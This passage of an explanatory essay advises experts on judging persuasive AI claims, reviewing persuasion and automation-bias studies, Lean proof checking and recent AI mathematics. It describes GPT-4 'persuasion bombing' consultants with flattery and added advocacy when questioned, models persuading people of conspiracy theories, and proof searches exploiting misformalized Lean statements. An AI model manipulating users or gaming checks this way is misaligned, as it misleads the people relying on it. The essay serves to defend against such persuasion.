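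Criteria supplied by the AI are the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the chemist reads in the ten pages that she should judge a first trial by a faint signal from the unobserved intermediate, not by yield. If a common impurity gives the same signal, the trial will seem to succeed whether or not the reaction works. Even if the system suggested this test in good faith, it has supplied both the claim and the standard for judging it. Brooks was in this position for three weeks, with ChatGPT as both the source of his theory and the judge of it. The chemist can avoid this by writing down what would count as success before she reads the argument, or by asking a colleague who hasn't read it to do so.

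Her reaction has at least two of these features, since it could hurt someone and would take a month to test. A much duller recommendation might have them too. If the system advises her to skip a safety test when she scales up a familiar reaction, on the grounds that similar reactions have all been fine, nobody in the department will find the advice odd. She should check that advice at least as carefully as the ten pages.

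## Know how well experts resist persuasion

The chemist has spent her career finding mistakes in other people's chemistry, so she might expect to resist a bad argument better than most people. But research on AI persuasion doesn't always use "expert" in that sense. A champion debater is an expert at persuading people. Someone who uses chatbots every day may know a lot about AI but nothing about the subject under discussion. Only an expert judging a question in her own field, such as a radiologist reading a scan, is in the chemist's position, but some of the most striking results are about debaters.

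### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each target rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell the targets whether their partner was human or AI.

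The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved people, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
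| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours using a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only about a point, which could be due to chance.

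The AI models apparently won by giving more information. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be perfect), and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had made things up.

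In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. These effects didn't last. Neither was detectable four and a half months later, and after five to ten months the AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. (The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable at all.)

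The participants in these experiments were people taking online surveys about public policy, where someone who changes their mind hasn't necessarily made a mistake, rather than experts judging their own field. The results show that AI can persuade the public more effectively than champion debaters can, but not that it can convince a chemist of a false claim about chemistry. Knowledge may help a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But these figures only compare AI with human persuaders, and knowing more than average about a policy is much less than expertise.

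Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade, whereas the chemist only asked for a cheaper route. This difference may matter less than it seems. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited five language models and found that they tried to persuade the user in virtually all everyday conversations, mostly with logic and numbers, the same methods used in the ten pages.

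### Doctors who get wrong advice

The best evidence on how well experts resist persuasion comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

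Experience helped a great deal, but even the veterans got more than half of those cases wrong. The supposed AI gave them only a rating and no argument, so part of the danger for an expert is simply seeing the AI's answer.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a similar result from a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide accurately, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help. The review adds that people defer more readily when an output is hard to verify, so someone who would need a month and a pressure vessel to check a claim may be more likely to accept it.

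In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so listening to the model helped overall. They adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

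Those averages combine cases with very different results. Doctors gave up their own correct answer in 2 of 25 cases when none of the cited sources seemed to support the model's wrong answer, and in 15 of 23 when at least one did.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio. When a source seemed to support the advice, correct advice persuaded doctors 77% of the time and wrong advice 65%, a ratio of about 1.2. When no source did, the rates were 34% and 8%, a ratio of about 4. A ratio of 4 would raise the chemist's estimate from 10% to about 31%, while a ratio of 1.2 would raise it only to about 12%. There were few cases, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, so the questions may have differed in other ways. But the pattern is still plausible, because a doctor who accepts advice despite weak sources probably has some reason of her own, such as a half-remembered case.

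It was reasonable for the doctors to trust the sources. In disagreements where either the doctor or the model was right and a source seemed to support the model, the model was right 121 times out of 144. A doctor who always gave way in such cases would have done well. The chemist would usually be wrong if she did the same, because about nine in ten of the claims she is judging are false.

Doctors can also be too hard to persuade. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. The paper also describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations.

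Showing experts the evidence behind an AI's output is an obvious way to reduce excessive distrust. According to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians are often skeptical of language models because they can't see how the model obtained its evidence. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compares an agentic system, whose reasoning physicians could inspect, with a non-agentic one. Physicians distrusted far fewer of the agentic system's correct outputs (4.6%, against 52.9% for the other system), but they trusted its incorrect outputs almost as often (23.9% against 27.4%).

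### Familiarity with AI

The chemist might hope that knowing how language models work will protect her. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people AI answers with explanations, some honest and some written to make a wrong answer look right. They varied the kind of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout, then measured the difference between people's trust in correct answers with honest explanations and their trust in wrong answers with misleading ones.

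There was hardly any difference. The most effective misleading explanations imitated experts by using citations or statistics, a neutral tone and the field's usual style of reasoning. People were most vulnerable on harder tasks and in fact-based subjects such as medicine and business, and less vulnerable in mathematics and law. Younger participants, those with less formal education and those who already trusted AI were the easiest to mislead. Highly educated participants relied more on their own knowledge and judged the explanations better.

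Participants experienced with AI trusted both misleading and honest explanations less. Their experience seems to have made them less trusting overall without clearly making them better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Training may not be enough either. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) cites a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues on automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily) among physicians trained in AI literacy.

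Education looks more promising than familiarity with AI, perhaps because educated people more often knew something relevant to the question. But Fan and colleagues measured trust rather than professional judgment, and a degree is only a rough sign of expertise on a given question.

### Arguing with the system

An expert who doubts an AI's answer will naturally question the AI. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues watched 72 management consultants do this with GPT-4, and Walsh describes the results in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The consultants had to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies.

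When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model added statistics and other information to support it. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the recommendation. If they continued to press, it used a wider range of appeals, defending its credibility and logic while building rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

This may still be consistent with the evidence that models tend to agree with their users, because the model could tell a consultant that their assessment was correct while continuing to defend its own recommendation. A consultant who noticed only the agreement might have thought the model had dealt with the criticism.

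The study is good evidence that questioning a model can produce more advocacy instead of a real check. It is weaker evidence that the advocacy works, because a list of tactics doesn't show how often they changed anyone's mind. An honest assistant with a correct answer would also write many of the same replies, such as a step-by-step calculation. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model may respond differently. Still, if the chemist asks about the unobserved intermediate and gets three more paragraphs defending it, she has learned very little, because she would probably have got them whether or not the intermediate exists.

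### Whether the truth has an advantage

It should be easier to argue for a true claim than a false one, because the evidence supports it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,724 Americans in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it.

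In the first experiment, which used a version of the model without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.7 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. With the ordinary model, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The difference between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant for either model, so arguing for the truth had no detectable advantage on average. But in the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for one.

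Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 vs. 3.84 on a five-point scale). This mildly supports the idea that false claims can be more convincing than true ones, but participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so they may just have liked being agreed with.

But the study also found that a second conversation correcting the model's false claims reduced belief to below its starting level. And when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Requiring accuracy therefore seems to favor true beliefs over false ones.

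Conspiracy theories are only a rough stand-in for false claims. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with definite answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants answered 30 questions, said how confident they were, and then discussed five with an advisor assigned to argue for a correct or incorrect answer. In the first three experiments, the participants were psychology students and the advisor was GPT-4.5, which was allowed to make things up. The fourth used a broader group of online participants and compared GPT-5 with human advisors.

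The table shows how often people who started with the other answer switched to the advisor's. It also includes the doctors from the dermatology study. Each ratio is the true column divided by the false column.

| Who was being persuaded | Advisor argued for a true answer | For a false answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first conversation, on answers they felt sure of | 84% | 57% | 1.5 |
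| Students, last conversation, on answers they felt least sure of | 76% | 82% | 0.9 |
| Online participants, mostly sure, persuaded by GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 1.2 |
| Online participants, mostly sure, persuaded by a person | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |
| Doctors, a cited source seemed to support the advice | 77% | 65% | 1.2 |
| Doctors, no cited source seemed to support it | 34% | 8% | 4 |

The students resisted falsehoods better than truths when they felt sure of their answers, but not when they were guessing. The 0.9 could easily be 1, since the difference between 76% and 82% wasn't significant. The chemist is more like the sure students when she reads about ordinary reactions, and more like the guessing ones when she reads about the intermediate. Being persuaded by a person was apparently better evidence than being persuaded by GPT-5, as the weaker claim predicts, though the difference between those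 ratios could be due to chance.

None of the students or online participants was an expert, and feeling sure of an answer didn't mean they knew it. They had initially answered only about half of the questions correctly.

Jones and colleagues also varied the advisor's record. In one experiment, some students had an advisor that argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and others had one that argued for a wrong answer each time. Without feedback on the correct answers, the two advisors were about equally persuasive in the fifth conversation, at 90% and 89%. In an otherwise identical experiment with feedback, the figures were 95% for the advisor that had been right and 61% for the one that had been wrong. People can learn to distrust a bad advisor, but only if they find out that its advice was bad, and even then it persuaded the students more often than not.

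### What to do before reading

Telling herself to be careful probably won't help the chemist much. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories. Warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds didn't weaken the effect. Warnings can also make people believe accurate information less. More specific precautions may work better, although there is little evidence for them.

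The chemist has already read these ten pages, but before she reads the argument in the next proposal, she could look at the claim alone and write down how likely she thinks it is and her main reasons. Researchers have tested this only indirectly. In studies by Chanda and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues, everyone committed to an answer first, and many people still abandoned correct ones, so this step is not enough on its own. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped it, so it may still have helped. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI as either a first or second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but that doesn't show which one protects better against wrong advice. At the least, a written estimate would show the chemist how far the argument had moved her.

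She can also write down what would change her mind. For the impossible reaction, she might list a measured spectrum of the intermediate or a usable yield in a small trial. She would leave out any explanation, however good, of why earlier attempts failed. None of the experiments described here tested this, and the nearest evidence, which doesn't involve AI, is discouraging. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 controlled trial in which cognitive forcing strategies, techniques meant to make doctors stop and consider alternatives, didn't reduce bias in diagnosis. A specific list of evidence might work better because it is more concrete than a general habit of reconsidering, but that is a guess.

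Limiting back-and-forth with the AI is the defense with the most evidence, but that evidence is mixed. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, an AI advisor tried to talk students out of correct answers they were very sure of. It succeeded 42% of the time in conversation and 17% of the time when it only stated the wrong answer. But Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a single tailored message worked about as well as a dialogue, and longer conversations weren't more persuasive in Jones and colleagues' experiments either. Most of the effect may come from the first full statement of the case, so an expert who has already read an AI's ten-page argument might gain little by refusing to discuss it.

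Avoiding the argument altogether can lead people to reject true answers. In the earlier conversations of that experiment, students without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers they had initially rejected and 48% of the false ones. When they saw only the answer, they accepted 25% of the true ones and 32% of the false ones. They were much harder to persuade, but they could no longer tell true from false. The chemist therefore shouldn't refuse to read arguments, because a good one contains information she can use.

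Walsh also reports suggestions that people who use these systems at work check facts outside the chat and ask for neutral, academic replies instead of confident ones. The second suggestion could easily backfire, since a neutral tone combined with citations was among the most effective ways to mislead Fan and colleagues' participants. A reasonable routine for the chemist would be to write down her estimate, read the argument once, list the claims she could check, and close the chat before checking them. Nobody seems to have tested that routine as a whole.

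## Check the claim without relying on the explanation

After the chemist closes the chat, she still has the claim that these two compounds, in this solvent and at this pressure, give a usable yield. A check of that claim is independent if its result doesn't depend on the AI's explanation. She can ask whether the result would be the same if the AI had explained the claim badly or not at all. Running the reaction would give the same yield either way, whereas a colleague who agrees after reading the AI's ten-page explanation might not have agreed after reading a bad one.

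The table lists the main kinds of check, starting with those that leave least to anyone's judgment.

| Check | What the result depends on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate that anyone can compute | Arithmetic | Very little, if people agree on what the claim is |
| A machine-checked proof | Logic, and a formal statement of the claim | The formal statement may not say what people meant |
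| An experiment or replication | What happens in the world | Noise, contamination, or measuring the wrong thing |
| A re-derivation by someone who hasn't read the AI's case | Another person's knowledge | Blind spots that person shares with the AI or the expert |

She can't just pick the top row, because no proof can show that an untried reaction works. For claims about the physical world, an experiment is usually the best check. But mathematics is the clearest example of accepting a strange claim without trusting its author.

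### A formula that fits in one post

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. He had found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The general form of the conjecture dates from 1939, and many mathematicians had believed it.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to take each point in space to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or squashes space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible close to any given point. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) describes the conjecture as the claim that a locally reversible map is also reversible as a whole. More exactly, the conjecture is that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes the first one.

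*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives Alpöge's map in full. It sends the point (x, y, z) to (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map would be reversible if the conjecture were true. But the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). It can't be reversed, because an inverse would have to send that one point back to all three.

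Anyone who remembers school algebra can check the collision. At the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then

f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The first point is even easier to check, and the third works because changing the signs of both x and y doesn't change xy. Calculating the determinant takes a page by hand or about a second on a computer.

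In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated 20 July, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map with Isabelle, a proof checker. The result has held up since. Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026), revised in November, treats the conjecture as refuted and constructs further counterexamples in every dimension above two. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

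Gao dates the first geometric explanation of the counterexample to 23 July, four days after the announcement. So mathematicians knew the claim was right before they understood why, and it made no difference whether or how well Claude had explained it.

The conjecture was unusually easy to refute in this way because one counterexample was enough. A proof would have had to cover infinitely many maps. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, two famous 20th-century mathematicians, both claimed to have one, but according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*, both attempts contained subtle errors. An expert can therefore ask whether a claim allows a certificate, as claims that something exists often do.

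Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, collected 113 problems, mostly unsolved, whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Some require an object, such as an arrangement of points, and a program can test whether it has every required property. Others require an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal, and the program compares the formula with the known value to as many as 20 digits. A match doesn't prove that the formula is right, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a high-confidence conjecture. They show the model at most five significant figures, to discourage it from fitting a formula to the answer, and use the remaining digits as a test. The same method works outside mathematics. If the chemist has unpublished measurements of a related compound, she learns more by asking the system to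 predict them than by showing it the measurements and asking whether they fit its theory.

### How Lean checks a proof

A single calculation can't verify most mathematical claims. For these, the closest thing to a certificate is a proof in a language such as Lean, which Bloom's benchmark required.

A mathematician or a model first writes the theorem in Lean, using exact definitions of every term. The proof follows as a chain of steps, each applying a rule of logic or an earlier theorem. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. The kernel applies the same check even if the proof's author is careless, sycophantic or scheming, and any commentary has no effect on the result.

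One easy way to cheat in Lean is to write the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Another is to assume extra axioms. Lean can list both, so a reader can rule them out in a minute.

The hard part is getting the statement right. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two), which nobody has managed. In Lean, she would state this as the claim that for every number N, there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime. If she forgets the words "greater than N", then p = 3 works for every N, and Lean will correctly accept a one-line proof of the obvious fact that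 at least one pair of twin primes exists.

This error, called misformalization, is more dangerous with an AI system than with a human author. A mathematician who found a one-line proof of a famous conjecture would suspect a typing error in the formal statement, but a program that searches for anything Lean accepts will find that proof first and stop searching.

Sometimes the original problem is flawed. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, writes up a Lean proof that AI systems produced for a question about factorials. The question is how large a certain gap between numbers can be, but easy examples make the gap enormous unless the theorem includes a condition that excludes them. Lean could not have identified the need for that condition. People had to decide what Erdős would have considered an interesting answer, much as DeepMind's graders did when they set aside technically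 correct answers that missed the point.

Zhang and colleagues built LeanMarathon partly to prevent this kind of mistake. Before the system tries to prove anything, one of its agents compares the original theorem with the Lean version, including the assumptions, definitions and conclusion. That agent doesn't receive the source proof, so an impressive proof can't influence its assessment of the statement. It can report a mismatch but can't edit the file. The system then formalized all seven theorems it was given from two research papers, leaving no placeholders. The agent is still a language model, so it makes sense for a person to read the seven statements as well.

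Reading a theorem's statement is far less work than reading its proof. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the first half of another famous problem, whether the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics have a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the result in November. They checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, and they didn't need to in order to believe the theorem.

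### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's best-known mathematical claim took much longer to assess than Alpöge's. On 8 September 2026 the company published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which presented a proof that, under the equations of fluid motion, a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite, in a finite time. The problem is one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents worked on it.

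The proof had a written version and a Lean version. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* quoted the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink, who doubted that anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper. But the Lean version had passed Lean's check, which gave mathematicians a good reason to believe the result.

On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* says the problem is probably not fatal. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

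If Hansen is right, Lean has verified the theorem but not the paper's explanation of it. A hole in the paper would therefore not refute the theorem, and a mathematician who wants to reuse a technique from page 90 can't assume that Lean has checked it. Sothanaphan's write-up of the Erdős proof also differs from its Lean file, but Sothanaphan marks where. For example, the write-up includes a lemma that its own argument never uses, with a note that the Lean file needs it.

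Someone who heard only that AI had solved Navier–Stokes might also think that OpenAI's proof covered a fluid left to itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that it establishes statements C and D in the official problem, which allow an outside force to push the fluid. Proving them counts as a solution under the official wording. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed the harder result, without an outside force, in a 79-page paper on 20 November. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when Hindustan Times reported on it, so outsiders couldn't yet check it.

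On the same day, Alpöge posted a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean code and comes with a four-page note in which he warns that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof, but the newspaper's other article says that nobody outside the team has reported confirming that the formal statement is the real hypothesis. Both could be true if the specialists only ran the code. Until someone clears that up, a mathematician can reasonably be very confident but not certain.

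OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October is harder to judge as a whole. Many have Lean proofs, but some don't, and the company warned that the unformalized results could contain errors. For the formalized results, somebody still has to read the statements. The unformalized ones are long, fluent arguments from an AI system, and an expert who believes one after reading it is in the same position as the chemist. Even a high success rate among the formalized papers shouldn't give a reader much confidence in the rest, because the results that a model failed to formalize may be the ones with mistakes.

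### Ideas that read well

The chemist can't check a reaction with a formal proof, so she needs an experiment. It should include a control, such as the same run without one of the two compounds, to show whether an impurity produces the signal. She also has to decide beforehand how dry the solvent must be, because the ten pages attribute earlier failures to traces of water, and the system could easily explain a failure of hers the same way.

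Two linked studies of AI research give the best evidence so far on how much difference it makes to try an idea instead of reading about it.

The first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), compared project ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing, who wrote one each, with ideas that an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style so that reviewers couldn't recognise the AI's prose. Then 79 researchers scored the ideas without knowing where they came from, and rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible.

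Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned each researcher one idea without revealing its source. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the core method. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code blind, on scales from 1 to 10.

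| Measure | Human ideas, before and after | Change | AI ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 to 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 to 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 to 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 to 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 to 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 to 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 to 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 to 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. They started ahead on every one and finished behind on every one.

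The AI ideas may not be worse, though. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, the final differences between human and AI ideas weren't statistically significant. Some were significant when they counted every review separately, but several reviews of the same paper aren't independent. The solid finding is that the AI ideas' scores fell more, which means the AI's proposals looked better than they were by a wider margin than the human ones did.

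Part of the fall may be due to the optimizer's curse. The agent generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, but only about 5% were left after duplicates were removed. A model then ranked these by comparing which looked more like papers a leading conference would accept, and in some cases one of the researchers picked the best by hand. The human writers submitted one idea each. If the ranking rewarded the same qualities as the reviewers did, the selection would favour ideas that read well.

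Another result is relevant to the stronger claim that a convincing case can count against an output. Among the AI ideas, excitement scores before and after the work had a moderate negative correlation, so the more exciting proposals tended to make less exciting papers. With only 24 ideas, this may be chance, and excitement scores don't measure whether an idea is true.

The study has other limits. It covers one kind of research, mostly projects on prompting language models, and the model it used is more than two years old. Of the 66 people who began, 23 didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons. The second set of reviewers saw a different kind of document from the first. The final scores are still people's opinions, though these reviewers were judging results instead of proposals.

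Li and Chen (2026) found something similar on a smaller scale in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*. They paired ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge that read only the text preferred the untested version in 10 of 26 pairs, and access to the literature didn't prevent this.

### Someone who hasn't read the case

If the chemist can't run the reaction this month, she can ask a colleague to work out the answer from scratch. She gives him the two compounds, the solvent and the pressure, and asks what he expects to happen. She doesn't send him the ten pages or tell him what result she hopes for.

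He will nearly always predict that an impossible-looking reaction won't happen, because he has read the same textbooks. Suppose he predicts success for 10% of the strange reactions that work and 1% of those that don't. Suppose also that she starts at 16%, her estimate after reading with the larger allowance for training on approval. A yes from him raises her estimate to about 65%, while a no lowers it only to 14%. So re-derivation rarely confirms a strange claim, and she shouldn't make much of a failure to confirm one, but a confirmation is strong evidence.

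If she gives him the ten pages first, his agreement is much weaker evidence. In the extreme case, exactly the same arguments that convinced her also convince him, and his agreement leaves her confidence in the claim at 16%. Asking a second AI system has the same weakness if its developers trained it on similar texts and ratings.

She can get more from him by asking a smaller question. He may have no useful opinion about the whole reaction, but he can calculate the energy of the unobserved intermediate from its structure alone. If his figure is close to the one in the ten pages, at least that number probably wasn't made up.

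### What a check is worth to the chemist

Suppose a claim that works is worth $100,000 to the chemist, and acting on a false one costs her $50,000 in equipment and the production she would plan around it. Of the 512 proposals that convince her in the earlier example, 80 work and 432 don't, which gives the 16%.

If she accepts all 512 proposals, she gains 800 and loses 2,160, an average net loss of about 2.7 per proposal. If she rejects them all, she neither gains nor loses anything, so she should reject them if those are her only two choices.

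Now suppose she can buy a perfect check. She acts on the 80 proposals that work and drops the rest, which gains 800, or about 1.6 per proposal. So the check is worth paying for if it costs less than 1.6 per proposal, or roughly $16,000. The reaction may still be worth testing even though it is much too doubtful to accept.

The value of a perfect check depends on how sure she is already.

| Chance that the claim is true | Average result of accepting untested | Most she should pay for a perfect check |
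|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.9 | 0.1 |
| 16% | −2.7 | 1.6 |
| 33% | 0 | 3.3 |
| 60% | +4.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | +8.5 | 0.5 |

The check is most valuable when a claim has a one in three chance of being true, because accepting and rejecting it are then equally good. If the check costs 1, the expert should reject claims below 10%, test those between 10% and 80%, and accept those above 80% without a test. An expert who only accepts or rejects will reject everything below 33%, including the claims between 10% and 33% that were worth testing.

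Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose her trial succeeds for 90% of the reactions that work and, because of contamination, seems to succeed for 5% of those that don't. Then 72 good proposals and about 22 bad ones pass. The trial is worth about 1.2 instead of 1.6, and a pass raises her estimate that the reaction works to 77%.

A check that isn't independent can be worthless. Suppose she looks for the faint signal that the ten pages recommended, and a common impurity produces it in 80% of the reactions that don't work. Then 72 good proposals pass along with 346 bad ones. A pass raises her estimate that the reaction works only from 16% to 17%, so she should still reject the proposal, as she would have without the test. She shouldn't run the test even if it is free. With these payoffs, a pass has to be at least 2.7 times as likely for a working reaction as for a failing one before it can change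 her decision.

She can also save money by starting with a small test. Suppose the full test is perfect and costs 1. If she runs it straight away, she ends up 0.56 ahead on average. Suppose also that testing a few milligrams in a borrowed sealed tube costs only 0.1, and that 90% of the working reactions and 30% of the others pass. If she runs the full test only on reactions that pass, she pays for it about 39% of the time and ends up 0.91 ahead on average, although she misses eight of the 80 working reactions. A few milligrams can also do less damage if the mixture turns out to be explosive.

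These calculations leave out factors such as the chance that a true claim leads to other true claims, or that someone gets hurt. The payoffs can include both. The risk of injury would increase the expected loss from acting on a false claim, but it might also increase the expected loss from testing the claim.

### Doubt can draw out evidence

So far the chemist has done every check herself. If she refuses to believe claims that come without evidence, she can sometimes get the system, or the company behind it, to supply that evidence.

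The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why in separate papers in 1981. Suppose sellers offer goods whose quality runs evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows the quality and can either prove it at no cost or keep quiet, but can't forge a proof. If buyers assume that a silent seller's goods are average, they will pay 50. Sellers with goods better than 50 will then show proof. The silent sellers now have only goods between 0 and 50, so buyers cut their offer to 25, and everyone above 25 shows proof too. This continues until only the worst sellers have a reason to keep quiet. Buyers who treat silence as the worst possible news therefore learn nearly everything, without wrongly rejecting any good products.

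This is the best case for a skeptical expert evaluating claims from AI. If mathematicians won't believe a proof without a Lean file, a company with a correct proof has good reason to publish one. If the chemist ignores energy estimates that come without input files, a system that ran the calculation can send them, so her skepticism leads her to dismiss very few true claims.

But the argument holds only under several conditions. The sender must want to be believed, know whether the claim is true, and have proof that the receiver can easily verify. The receiver must also know that such proof would exist if the claim were true. Otherwise, the sender might be silent only because it has no proof to show. The proof must also cover the whole claim, which a one-sided selection of genuine references doesn't do.

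Her reaction meets few of these conditions. The system can't run it, so it probably lacks evidence that would show whether it works, and it couldn't send her a measured spectrum no matter how skeptical she was. Suppose that ten out of 100 claims are true, and the system can prove six of those. If she believes only what it proves, she accepts six true claims and no false ones, but misses the other four true ones. If it can prove none of the ten, the same rule makes her miss them all, and her doubt has produced no evidence.

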